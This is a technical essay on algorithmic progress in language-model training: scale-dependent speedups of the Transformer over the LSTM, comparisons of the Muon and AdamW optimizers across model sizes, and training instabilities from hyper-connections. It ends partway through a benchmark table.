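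Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 C^(−0.067)

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4.

The speedup grows because the exponents differ. To match the loss of a Transformer trained with C operations, the LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The speedup is the ratio of the two, so it grows as C^0.39. Every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies the speedup by about 2.4.

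### Scale-dependent and scale-invariant improvements

Gundlach and colleagues call an improvement scale-invariant if its speedup is the same at every compute budget, and scale-dependent if the speedup changes with the budget. A single measurement of a scale-dependent improvement gives its speedup at only one compute budget.

Most of the newer refinements to the Transformer appear to be nearly scale-invariant. A "Retro" Transformer that undoes four of them (SwiGLU, a newer way of encoding token positions, Pre-Norm with RMSNorm, and a newer learning-rate schedule) had a fitted scaling exponent of 0.089, against 0.093 for the modern version. The two curves are nearly parallel, though the difference of 0.004 would still add up to a factor of about 2.5 over nine orders of magnitude.

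The combined speedup from these refinements was also smaller than their separate effects implied. When the team removed them one at a time from a 3.6-million-parameter model, the individual speedups multiplied to 3.55, but the modern Transformer's measured speedup over the Retro version was 1.33. An old component may hurt a modern model more than it hurt the design it came from. Researchers who test changes one by one and multiply the gains can therefore overestimate the total even at a single model size.

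Adam's advantage over stochastic gradient descent (SGD) also looked constant across scales. SGD applies one learning rate to all parameters, while Adam adjusts the step for each parameter. At 3.6 million parameters, SGD needed 1.67 times as much compute as AdamW, a common version of Adam, and the two scaling curves had nearly the same slope. But the finding holds only under narrow conditions. The SGD runs were less stable, and the team found it almost impossible to scale up SGD with batches larger than 128 sequences. Large training runs use far bigger batches, so Adam's practical advantage in them could be greater than 1.67 times. By contrast, the lead of newer optimizers over AdamW tends to shrink as models grow.

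The other large scale-dependent improvement in the analysis was the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' rule for dividing compute between parameters and text to the Chinchilla rule. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the speedup from the Chinchilla scaling law, without training any models. They estimated speedups of about 2.6 at 10^16 operations, 1.0 at 10^19 and 3.4 at 10^22, and at least tenfold at frontier scale. The older rule was almost optimal near 10^19 operations, so a comparison at that scale would have shown almost no benefit from switching.

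Together, these estimates give a total speedup of 3,360 times over the LSTM at 2023 compute budgets. The team attributes 88% of this to the two scale-dependent changes. Because speedups multiply, the percentage is a share of the speedup's logarithm. The two changes account for a factor of nearly 1,300, and everything else accounts for about 2.6.

### Good ideas that look weak in small models

A small test overrates LConv, which scales badly. It underrates the Transformer, but this error is mild because an advantage of 7.9 at small scale would be enough to persuade people to adopt it, even if that figure greatly understates the eventual benefit.

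Ideas whose gains start near zero are at higher risk of rejection. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) drew a similar distinction between compute-dependent and compute-independent improvements, and tested examples of both in small GPT-style models at two sizes. The compute-independent ones gave a combined speedup of up to 3.5 times. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller models worse and roughly matched the baseline at the larger size. This trend is in the expected direction, but the experiment stopped before any of them overtook the baseline.

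Mixture-of-experts models may be a more important example. Gundlach and colleagues did not test them, but assigned them a constant speedup of at most 2-fold based on earlier studies. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found much larger gains over dense models, 7-fold at 10^22 operations in one and 20-fold at 10^20 in the other. Their estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

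Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers compare the models. A commenter on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a LessWrong post introducing the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, notes that a sparse model needs more text for each parameter it uses. By the commenter's reading of one study, a model that activates one part in eight gets a 3-fold speedup, but only with three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model. If a researcher trains both models at the ratio that suits the dense one, the sparse model looks worse than it is, as the Switch Transformer can when researchers scale it by rules made for other models.

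### From 10^17 to 10^25 operations

The total of 3,360 depends on a very long extrapolation. By the 6ND rule, the largest LSTM run took about 10^17 operations and the largest Transformer run about 2 × 10^17. Frontier models in 2023 used around 10^25, up to 100 million times as much. Xiao's fits, described earlier, misplaced a crossover by more than a factor of ten when extrapolated over a much smaller range.

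Even the 29-fold figure appears to lie outside the tested range. According to the fitted curve, an LSTM given 10^17 operations would only get down to a loss of about 4.8, and would need about eight times as much compute to reach 4.4. In the range where the team trained both networks, the curves support an advantage that clearly grows, from about 8-fold to perhaps 14-fold, and this growth is the best-supported part of the result.

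Extrapolating this far makes the total speedup very sensitive to small errors in the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The statistical errors on the exponents were far smaller than 25%, but the team expects most of the uncertainty to come from tuning, the data and the assumed irreducible loss. The first version of the paper put the total for 2023 at 6,930×, about twice the present figure. In every variation, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress, so that conclusion is more certain than any particular total.

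Another difficulty is that the team used a single-layer LSTM based on a strong recipe from 2017 and left out later variants. They made some effort to be fair to it. They removed dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, which lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. They also tried a two-layer version, which did worse at every size they tested. But nobody would build a frontier-scale LSTM with one enormous layer, and the best depth may well increase with size. The team accept that thorough tuning at every scale might improve the LSTM's slope, which researchers have studied far less than the Transformer's.

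The short contexts could bias the result either way. All sequences were 128 tokens long, too short to show much of the Transformer's strength on long passages. But the LSTM's training cut off gradients after 32 tokens, a setting taken from the 2017 recipe. This could have held back the larger LSTMs more than the smaller ones. Repeating the runs with a longer cutoff would show whether the 32-token limit contributed to the difference in slope.

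### Earlier estimates of the Transformer's contribution

Results from machine translation give some independent support for a growing advantage. Sanderson and colleagues used the training costs in the original 2017 Transformer paper to estimate a 20- to 50-fold speedup over the best earlier systems. Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold speedup over a 2014 system on English-to-French translation. The original Transformers used between 3 × 10^18 and 2.3 × 10^19 operations, far more than the small models of Gundlach and colleagues. Their advantage was larger than 7.9-fold but smaller than the 91-fold advantage that, according to Forethought, the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper had extrapolated for that scale. The comparison is only a rough check, because the task was different and some of the rival systems were not LSTMs.

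In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which parameters and data become steadily more effective each year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. At that rate, the total speedup from 2014 to 2023 is about 22,000-fold. The uncertainty is large, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time in the conference version.

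Ho and colleagues put the Transformer's own contribution at 7.2-fold, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. (Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 60-fold estimate to them, but that figure matches Hernandez and Brown's translation result, which Ho and colleagues only cite.) The estimate's closeness to 7.9 is probably a coincidence. Ho and colleagues assumed that the Transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale, which makes the speedup almost constant, and they calculated 6.6 at 10^22 operations and 7.2 at 10^25.

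The curves of Gundlach and colleagues, extended to 10^22 operations, give a speedup of more than 300, far above the upper limit of 28 that Ho and colleagues found at that budget. The older data cannot show which estimate is right, because few researchers are likely to have trained LSTMs with anywhere near that much compute. Ho and colleagues also tried statistical models with changing exponents, which predicted held-out results about as well as the model they chose.

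They had themselves warned that the 22,000-fold figure ignored scale dependence and that they had not observed a gain that large anywhere in their data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, explains how the figure could arise without a steady flow of new ideas. If developers had switched to the Transformer in 2018 and then only increased compute until 2025, the Transformer's lead over the LSTM would have kept growing. A method that compares each year's models with the old baseline would have recorded that growth as new algorithmic progress.

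Whether progress appears at all can therefore depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to dense Transformers if the mixture-of-experts speedup is a constant factor of 2. Forethought notes that in the first version of the paper, the total speedup from 2017 to 2025 also depended on compute, at 21,400-fold when compute grew as it actually did but only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 operations. Researchers limited to that budget would have missed most of the benefit of the methods they already had.

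## Optimizers whose advantage over AdamW shrinks

In small models, several newer optimizers reach a given loss with clearly less compute than AdamW, the standard choice for almost a decade. One team found that this advantage fell from 1.4-fold to 1.1-fold as models grew from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Another team kept it near 1.4-fold over almost the same range by changing how they scaled the settings with model size. If the advantage does shrink with scale, the new optimizers may offer little or no benefit at frontier scale. But if poor settings caused the decline, developers who rejected these optimizers because of results from larger runs made a mistake.

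### One step per weight or one per matrix

For each weight matrix W, training computes a gradient G, a matrix of the same shape whose entries give the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. The optimizer uses G to update W. Stochastic gradient descent subtracts a multiple of G, W ← W − ηG, where η is the learning rate. But G is noisy because it comes from one batch of text, and its entries differ greatly in size.

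AdamW deals with both problems. For each weight w with gradient g, it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η·m/(√v + ε) − ηλw

Averaging reduces the noise, and dividing by √v gives every weight a step of similar size. The small number ε prevents division by zero, and the last term is weight decay, with strength λ.

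AdamW treats a matrix as a list of unrelated numbers. Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on the matrix as a whole. Any matrix M factors as UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold sets of perpendicular directions and Σ holds the singular values, the amounts by which M stretches each direction. In a typical gradient a few singular values are much larger than the rest, so an ordinary step moves the layer mostly in those few directions. Muon makes the singular values equal:

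M ← βM + G

O = UVᵀ, where M = UΣVᵀ

W ← W − ηsO − ηλW

The factor s depends only on the shape of the matrix. Factoring every matrix exactly at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, usually five. It first shrinks M until no singular value exceeds 1. Each round then replaces every singular value σ with

3.4445σ − 4.7750σ³ + 2.0315σ⁵.

After five rounds, singular values of 0.1 and 1 become 0.71 and 0.70. The tenfold difference between them is gone, though neither value is exactly 1. Muon does this only for the matrices inside the layers, and AdamW usually handles the other parameters, such as the tables that convert tokens to vectors.

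Two older, related optimizers, Shampoo and SOAP, also use the matrix structure. Shampoo keeps running averages L of GGᵀ and R of GᵀG, which record how the gradient's rows vary with one another and how its columns do, and steps along L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4). If L and R contain only the current gradient, this expression equals UVᵀ, the Muon step without momentum. SOAP uses L and R to rotate the gradient into directions that are roughly uncorrelated, runs Adam there, and rotates the result back. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shampoo and SOAP need much more memory than AdamW, while Muon needs less because it does not store v.

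### Ten alternatives against a tuned AdamW

Developers of new optimizers have mostly claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. To check such claims, Wen, Hall and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2026, first released in September 2025). They trained Llama-style models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters on 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter.

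Most of the effort went into tuning. In six of the smaller settings, the team varied one hyperparameter at a time for each optimizer, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change did. They then identified the hyperparameters whose best values shifted with scale and retuned only those in six more settings. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they used fitted curves to extrapolate the best values. A full sweep for AdamW at that size and the compute-optimal amount of data lowered the loss by at most 0.003 compared with the extrapolated values.

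The team measured speedup in tokens. For models of the same size, this is equivalent to measuring it in compute, excluding the optimizer's own calculations. The table gives final validation losses for AdamW and Muon at the shortest and longest training lengths.

| Parameters | Data relative to compute-optimal | AdamW | Muon | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 1× | 3.529 | 3.464 | 0.065 |
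| 130 million | 8× | 3.262 | 3.240 | 0.022 |
| 300 million | 1× | 3.264 | 3.224 | 0.040 |
| 300 million | 8× | 3.043 | 3.032 | 0.011 |
| 520 million | 1× | 3.110 | 3.073 | 0.037 |
| 520 million | 8× | 2.913 | 2.900 | 0.013 |

The differences in loss shrink down the table, but the speedup they represent depends on how quickly AdamW's loss falls with more data. At 130 million parameters, doubling the data from 1× to 2× lowered AdamW's loss by 0.120, so Muon's lead of 0.065 is equivalent to about half a doubling, or a speedup of 1.4 to 1.5 times. At 8× the lead is only a third as large, but the doubling from 4× to 8× lowered AdamW's loss by only 0.060, so Muon's lead still equals the gain from at least 1.3 times the data. Across the matrix methods, Wen and colleagues found that the speedup rose with more data and fell with larger models.

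No optimizer achieved more than a 1.4× speedup over AdamW. Up to 520 million parameters, the matrix methods reached about 1.3×, while methods that treat each weight separately stayed below 1.2×. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup from Muon and SOAP had fallen to about 1.1×, and NAdamW, a small modification of AdamW that uses Nesterov momentum, did about as well. Muon no longer led on benchmarks either. After 193 billion tokens, the average scores were 67.15 for AdamW, 66.98 for Muon and 66.70 for NAdamW.

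### How a weak baseline produces a speedup

Many papers on new optimizers took their AdamW settings from the GPT-3 recipe, which uses a learning rate of 0.0006 for models of about 100 million parameters. Wen and colleagues found that raising the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as many of those papers claimed. In their own sweep at 130 million parameters, the best rate was 0.008, more than ten times the GPT-3 value. Halving that rate raised the loss from 3.529 to 3.550, an increase equal to a third of Muon's lead over AdamW at that size. Quadrupling it made training fail, with a final loss of 7.781.

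Giving every optimizer the same settings does not make the comparison fair. Lion, an optimizer that uses only the sign of an averaged gradient, did best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so a shared value would put one of them at a disadvantage. The order of the training text can also matter. The original Sophia experiments used a properly tuned learning rate for AdamW, but their code did not fully shuffle the data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it is with shuffled data. With shuffled data, Sophia offered no significant speedup below half a billion parameters.

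False gains also arise when researchers compare optimizers before training ends. In most runs, the learning rate falls towards zero at the end. While the rate is high, the weights bounce around a good solution, which adds to the loss. This extra loss disappears as the rate falls, but its size depends on the optimizer and its settings, so the optimizer that is ahead halfway may not be ahead at the end. In these experiments, the loss curves of different optimizers sometimes crossed several times while the rate was falling. Wen and colleagues note that Kaddour and colleagues saw such reversals in a 2023 audit of optimizers and other training tricks on models similar to BERT and T5. A well-tuned AdamW remained competitive in that audit too.

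### A second benchmark with a different winner

*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025), published the same month, reports a similar comparison based on 2,900 training runs. Its dense models had 124 to 720 million parameters. At the largest size, the best optimizers were AdEMAMix, which adds a second, much slower running average of the gradient to AdamW, and MARS, which uses the change from the previous gradient to reduce noise. Both clearly beat Muon, whereas Wen and colleagues had found Muon ahead of MARS.

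The two teams also disagree about long runs. Semenov and colleagues found that at 720 million parameters, SOAP beat AdamW up to the compute-optimal training length, but AdamW overtook it in a run about three times as long. Wen and colleagues found that SOAP's lead grew with more data. One possible reason is that Semenov's team tuned its settings near the compute-optimal length and kept them for longer runs, while Wen's team retuned some settings at each length.

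Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. The other team did its most thorough tuning with batches of about 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, which favors methods designed to average out noise. Batch size cannot explain the result at 720 million parameters, where the other team used batches of 1 million tokens. For that size, Wen and colleagues point to the other team's learning rates, which were two to eight times lower than the best ones in their 520-million-parameter sweeps. Their argument may account for the ranking of MARS and Muon, but they did not test AdEMAMix, so they have no evidence against its first-place ranking.

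The original Muon applied no weight decay to the matrices inside the layers. Semenov and colleagues found that adding it improved Muon greatly at 124, 210 and 720 million parameters, and that without it, Muon got worse relative to other methods as models grew.

### Why the right settings depend on width

Qiu, Chen and colleagues suggest in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) that the shrinking speedups came mainly from badly chosen settings in the larger models. The right rule for carrying settings over from a small model differs between Muon and AdamW, and the team derived it from muP (maximal update parametrization), the transfer method that Xiao had also tried. muP sets the learning rate so that one training step changes every layer's output by about the same amount at any width.

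A layer multiplies an input vector x, which has d_in entries, by a matrix W to give d_out outputs, each a sum of d_in products. The weights are random at the start of training, so the products partly cancel, and if the typical size of the entries of x doesn't depend on d_in, the sum grows only as √d_in. Initial weights of size 1/√d_in therefore keep the outputs about the same size as d_in grows.

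The change from a training step does not cancel in this way. For a single training example the gradient is G = δxᵀ, where δ records how the loss responds to each output. On another input x′, this matrix produces δ(x·x′). The inputs to a layer resemble one another, so the product x·x′ grows in proportion to d_in. Adam rescales every entry of the gradient to a size of about 1, and its step therefore changes each output by about η·d_in. Keeping that change constant requires

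η ∝ 1/d_in.

Muon's step is different. The matrix δxᵀ has only one nonzero singular value, |δ||x|, and Muon sets it to 1 by dividing. The change in the output is then η·δ(x·x′)/(|δ||x|). Here x·x′ grows as d_in, |x| grows as √d_in, and each entry of δ/|δ| has size of about 1/√d_out. Each output therefore changes by about η√(d_in/d_out), and keeping this constant requires

η ∝ √(d_out/d_in).

In most hidden layers, the input and output dimensions (d_in and d_out) grow together, so Muon's learning rate should stay the same as the model widens. But AdamW's should fall to a third when the width triples from 512 to 1,536. A researcher who applied AdamW's rule to Muon would give the wider model a third of the learning rate it needs.

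Weight decay needs a separate scaling rule. In the formulas above, each step shrinks the weights by the fraction ηλ. Qiu and colleagues found that this fraction should fall as 1/width for all the optimizers they tested, as Xiao had already found for AdamW. With AdamW, the learning rate η already falls as 1/width, so a constant λ happens to give the right result. With Muon, η stays constant, so the same λ makes weight decay three times too strong at a width of 1,536. This error grows with width, which makes the optimizer appear to scale badly.

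### The same model shapes, a speedup of 1.4

Qiu and colleagues tested these rules on models with the same widths and depths as Wen and colleagues' models, which they count as 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer thoroughly on the smallest model, where the loss was 3.236 for AdamW and 3.178 for Muon. For every optimizer, including AdamW, they then scaled up using muP and the 1/width rule for weight decay. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all kept a speedup of around 1.4 over AdamW up to the largest model.

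When the team instead kept the learning rate and weight decay constant, the gains quickly disappeared as models grew. They also tried scaling both settings for Muon in proportion to 1/width, which works well for AdamW. With that rule, Muon's speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1, about what Wen and colleagues had measured for a model of the same shape.

To check the transferred settings, the team halved and doubled the learning rate and weight decay in the larger models. No change improved the loss by more than the noise floor of 0.1%, which is equivalent to about 2% of compute. This is good evidence that the speedup did not come from mistuning those two settings, either for AdamW or for the other optimizers.

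The evidence on what went wrong in the earlier benchmark is weaker. Wen and colleagues tuned Muon's learning rate directly up to 520 million parameters instead of using a crude scaling rule, and their version of Muon includes a shape factor similar to the one muP requires. Weight decay is a more likely cause. As models grew, they retuned four hyperparameters for AdamW, including weight decay, but only the learning rate for Muon. They kept a hyperparameter fixed if a single value came within 0.0064 of the best loss in every small-scale experiment. At 520 million parameters and 8× data, Muon's lead was 0.013, so an error within that tolerance could have hidden up to half of it.

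The studies also differ in other ways. Qiu and colleagues trained only at 20 tokens per parameter, with batches of about 130,000 tokens and text from a different source. Their widest model was only three times as wide as the one they tuned. As in Xiao's runs, training length grew with model size, which muP does not account for, and the best learning rate drifted slowly downwards. Qiu and colleagues warn that the rule may fail at larger sizes.

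### No gain at 2.7 billion parameters, or a constant one

The two results lead to very different forecasts. Suppose the speedup falls along a straight line in the logarithm of model size, through 1.4 at 0.1 billion parameters and 1.1 at 1.2 billion:

S(N) = 1.4 − 0.3 × ln(N/0.1)/ln 12, with N in billions.

Each 12-fold increase in size lowers the speedup by 0.3, so the last 0.1 of the gain disappears after size grows by a further factor of 12^(1/3), or about 2.3. The extrapolated line reaches a speedup of 1, meaning no gain over AdamW, at about 2.7 billion parameters. At 8 billion it gives 0.87, so AdamW would be ahead. The same naive extrapolation of Qiu and colleagues' results stays at 1.4 at any size.

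Two endpoints are not enough to show that the speedup declines in a straight line. If the part of the speedup above 1 instead shrank by a constant factor with each increase in size, Muon would still be 3 or 4% ahead at 8 billion parameters and would never fall behind. Wen and colleagues made a more careful forecast by fitting separate scaling laws to AdamW and Muon, which predict that Muon will be slightly worse at 7 billion parameters with compute-optimal data. Their formulas give a loss of 2.573 for Muon and 2.571 for AdamW. The difference of 0.002 is smaller than the typical errors of the two fits, 0.005 and 0.003, so the forecast amounts to a tie.

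*Muon Is Scalable for LLM Training*, by Liu and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had reported a larger and equally steady speedup of about twofold for models from 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues criticise that study for carrying settings over between optimizers and for comparing unfinished runs. An AdamW baseline that was equally undertuned at every size would inflate the speedup without making it shrink as models grow. This could explain why Liu and colleagues found the same trend as Qiu and colleagues but a larger speedup.

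One test that takes relatively little compute would be to repeat Wen and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter runs with the 1/width rule for weight decay. If the speedup over AdamW rose from 1.1 towards 1.4, that would mean tuning had caused most of the decline. A more conclusive test would compare fully trained models above 2.7 billion parameters, with settings checked separately for each optimizer. At 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, each run would take about 6 × 10^21 operations, 34 times as many as a run at 1.2 billion.

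### Evidence from 2026

*Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, February 2026) showed that forecasts based on a separate curve for each optimizer are unreliable, because very different combinations of constants fit the same runs almost equally well. In the paper's fit for AdamW, one constant was estimated at 4,966 with an uncertainty of 4,612. The paper proposed a single law shared by all the optimizers, in which changing the optimizer only multiplies the effective number of parameters or tokens. Fitted to models below a billion parameters, this law predicted losses at 1.5 billion with less than half the error of the separate curves.

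According to this law, one token with Muon is worth 1.41 tokens with AdamW in Llama-style models and 2.08 in OLMo models, while the effective number of parameters barely changes. These figures resemble those of Qiu and of Liu, but they are weak evidence that the gain is constant, because the law assumes a constant multiplier. The law's fitting error was also about 20 times as large for Muon's OLMo results as for AdamW's.

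*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the original benchmark by some of the same researchers, gives better evidence. It again measured a speedup over AdamW of only about 1.1 for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. The speedup rose to between 1.2 and 1.3 when the researchers replaced weight decay with Hyperball, a method that holds the overall size of each weight matrix and each update constant.

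Their explanation also clarifies why weight decay matters so much. Many layers feed into a normalization step, which cancels any change in the size of the weights, so only the direction of the weight matrix affects the output. A step of a given length turns a large matrix less than a small one. Weight decay limits the matrix's size, so it determines how fast the direction changes. In theory, that speed depends mainly on the product ηλ, which Qiu and colleagues scale as 1/width.

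The result supports the view that poor control of weight size caused part of the decline. However, it doesn't separate Muon's benefit from that of Hyperball, which also helps Adam. On a public benchmark that counts the steps needed to reach a loss of about 3.28, Hyperball cut Adam's count from 5,625 to 4,875 and left Muon's at 3,325, so Muon's advantage shrank. Wen and colleagues also report an 8-billion-parameter run in which Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's. This is a single comparison, and the team chose the settings for both runs by hand, without the tuning they called for in their first paper. Still, the straight line predicts that Muon would trail AdamW at that size.

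Other comparisons at small sizes leave the trend unclear. In *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026), Muon's validation loss is lower than AdamW's by 0.057 at 124 million parameters, 0.042 at 350 million and 0.041 at 760 million. The lead narrows and then holds, but each loss is uncertain by up to about 0.01, so these numbers are compatible with either forecast.

Khona and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia did far larger runs, training mixture-of-experts models with Muon and AdamW. They used up to about 5 × 10^22 operations, some 300 times the compute of a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. One model had 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion were active for each token, and trained on 3 trillion tokens. With the same batch size, Muon gave a lower training loss with fewer spikes. The model trained with Muon scored 58.2 on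 MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 54.5 with AdamW, and 82.5 against 79.7 on mathematics. The coding averages were equal.

In a 72-billion-parameter model, Muon also reached a lower loss than AdamW. It scored higher on coding (63.5 against 59.0) but lower on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0). Muon used twice AdamW's batch size. Khona and colleagues do not convert the results into a speedup. They scaled Muon's updates to match the size of AdamW's, then gave both optimizers the same learning rate, and did not report a separate search for each. The runs therefore show that Muon can still be ahead at this scale, but not whether its speedup is 1.1 or 1.4.

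The Nvidia results point to a benefit that small experiments tend to miss, which is that Muon trains well with large batches. The Nvidia team used batches of 25 million tokens and more, at least 60 times the smallest batches of Wen and colleagues. Large batches let more chips work on the same step, but beyond some size AdamW trains less efficiently or becomes unstable. Muon continued to train well at two and three times the standard batch size. Qiu and colleagues had expected this, and described the speedups they measured with small batches as a lower bound. SOAP needed changes before it could compete at this scale. Its standard version recovered from early oscillations at 621 million parameters but diverged at 8 billion. The team fixed this by basing each step on up-to-date gradient statistics.

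Moonshot also trained Kimi K2, a model with around a trillion parameters, using a variant of Muon that prevents attention scores from growing too large. This shows that Muon can work in a very large run, but it can't be used to measure a speedup over AdamW because Moonshot did not publish a matching AdamW run.

### Training time and fine-tuning

An optimizer that needs fewer tokens than AdamW saves computation only if its own calculations don't cancel the savings. For a square matrix of width d, Muon's five Newton-Schulz iterations take about 30d³ operations per update, while training on a batch of B tokens takes 6d²B, so the overhead is about 5d/B. This is about 6% at a width of 1,536 and a batch of 131,000 tokens, and below 0.1% at a width of 4,096 and a batch of 25 million. Actual training time also depends on how well the code spreads whole matrices over many chips.

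Small experiments can overstate how much Muon slows training. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons on equal data, including two with small language models, but AdamW was ahead on language given equal training time. The standard Muon code spent more than half of the training time on the optimizer step. Volkova and colleagues found that Muon's gain per token in their OLMo models almost disappeared when they measured the data term in seconds on eight GPUs, with the multiplier falling from 2.08 to 1.01. They warn that such figures depend heavily on the implementation. Much of this time penalty should disappear with better code and the larger batches used in frontier training.

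A different reversal appears after fine-tuning, the further training on a narrower set of examples that developers usually do before releasing a model. In November 2026, Li, Gai and colleagues reported in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* that Muon keeps its advantage after fine-tuning only if the amount of pretraining data is modest. With enough data, the model pretrained with AdamW ends up better, and larger models reach that point with fewer pretraining tokens per parameter.

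Li and colleagues attribute this to how well a model's predictions withstand fine-tuning, which shifts the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. A correct prediction is safer when the gap between the right token's score and the others is large relative to the spread of the wrong tokens' scores. Muon produces the larger ratio of gap to spread when pretraining data is limited, but AdamW does when data is plentiful. For a simplified linear model, the team proved that after a single update, the ratio for plain gradient descent gains on Muon's as the amount of data grows. In simulations, the trend continued over longer training. If the pattern holds at frontier scale, a developer could choose Muon for its lower pretraining loss and still release a worse model.

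## Methods that became unstable in larger runs

Hyper-connections and the Muon optimizer both helped small models but caused instability in larger runs. Hyper-connections amplified signals as they passed from layer to layer, while Muon made some attention scores grow so large that training could have failed. Developers traced the cause of each problem, changed the method, and used the revised version to train a model with at least a trillion parameters.

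### How a training run breaks down

Divergence usually comes from repeated multiplication by a number slightly larger than 1. Take a single weight w with loss ½λw², a bowl whose lowest point is at 0 and whose curvature is λ. The gradient is λw, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

w ← w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w.

If ηλ is 0.5, each step halves the distance to the minimum. If ηλ is 2.1, each step multiplies w by −1.1, so the weight jumps over the minimum and lands 10% further away on the other side. After 60 such steps it is 304 times as far away as at the start, and the loss is about 93,000 times as high.

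Training is therefore stable only while λ stays below 2/η. In a real network the curvature changes as the weights move, and it tends to rise until it reaches this limit, according to earlier research summarized in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The loss then spikes, and often the weights land in a less curved region and training recovers. Adam has a different limit but can produce the same kind of spike.

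In other failures, some quantity inside the network, such as the largest attention score, grows over thousands of steps until the network can no longer learn. Larger models usually have more layers and train for longer, so both kinds of growth can go further.

### Several residual streams instead of one

With ordinary residual connections, the original signal keeps a weight of exactly 1, however many parts of the network follow. Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, replace this single stream of information with several parallel ones, typically four. If the rows of X are the streams, each attention or feed-forward part f updates them by

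X ← BX + C·f(AX).

A combines the streams into one input for f, C distributes the output among the streams, and B mixes the streams with one another. The network learns all three. Since f still works on a single vector of the usual width, the extra arithmetic is negligible. In preliminary tests at DeepSeek, hyper-connections lowered the loss by 0.027, and the mixing matrix B alone lowered it by 0.022 (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *mHC*).

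B also causes the instability, because the original signal is multiplied by each part's mixing matrix in turn. Suppose there are two streams and every part uses the same matrix, with rows (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1). Each stream then keeps its own content and adds a tenth of the other's. If both streams start at 1, they reach 1.1 after one part, 1.21 after two and 304 after sixty. The table gives the total amplification for several gains per part.

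| Gain per step | 12 layers (24 steps) | 18 layers (36 steps) | 30 layers (60 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 1.01 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 1.05 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 19 |
| 1.10 | 9.8 | 31 | 304 |
| 1.14 | 23 | 112 | 2,600 |

These are the depths of the three model sizes in DeepSeek's experiments. Each layer has two parts, and the model mixes its streams once for each part, so a 30-layer model mixes them 60 times. A gain of 1.10 per mix amplifies a signal tenfold in the shallowest model and 304-fold in the deepest. Gradients travel back through the same matrices, so they can explode or fade in the same way.

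### A loss surge at 27 billion parameters

Xie and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models with 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The largest used 4.1 billion parameters per token and was trained on 262 billion tokens, which took about 6.5 × 10^21 operations. They trained versions of it with ordinary residual connections, hyper-connections, and a repaired form of hyper-connections.

The loss of the model with unrepaired hyper-connections surged around step 12,000 of 50,000, and its gradients became erratic. By then it had trained on about 63 billion tokens, more than the 39 billion in the standard run of the 3-billion-parameter model. A team that tested only that smaller run might have seen nothing wrong. DeepSeek published no stability measurements for unrepaired hyper-connections at 3 or 9 billion parameters, so whether the instability also occurred at those sizes is unknown.

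To find the cause, the team multiplied together the mixing matrices of the 27-billion-parameter model. The largest row sum of absolute values in the product is the worst-case amplification of the signal, and the largest such column sum is the worst-case amplification of the gradient. Both would be 1 with ordinary residual connections, but they peaked at about 3,000 with hyper-connections. An average gain of only 1.14 per step is enough to reach that level.

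Despite these problems, the model beat the baseline on all eight benchmarks that the team reported.

| Benchmark | Baseline | Hyper-connections | Repaired (mHC) |
|---|---|---|---|
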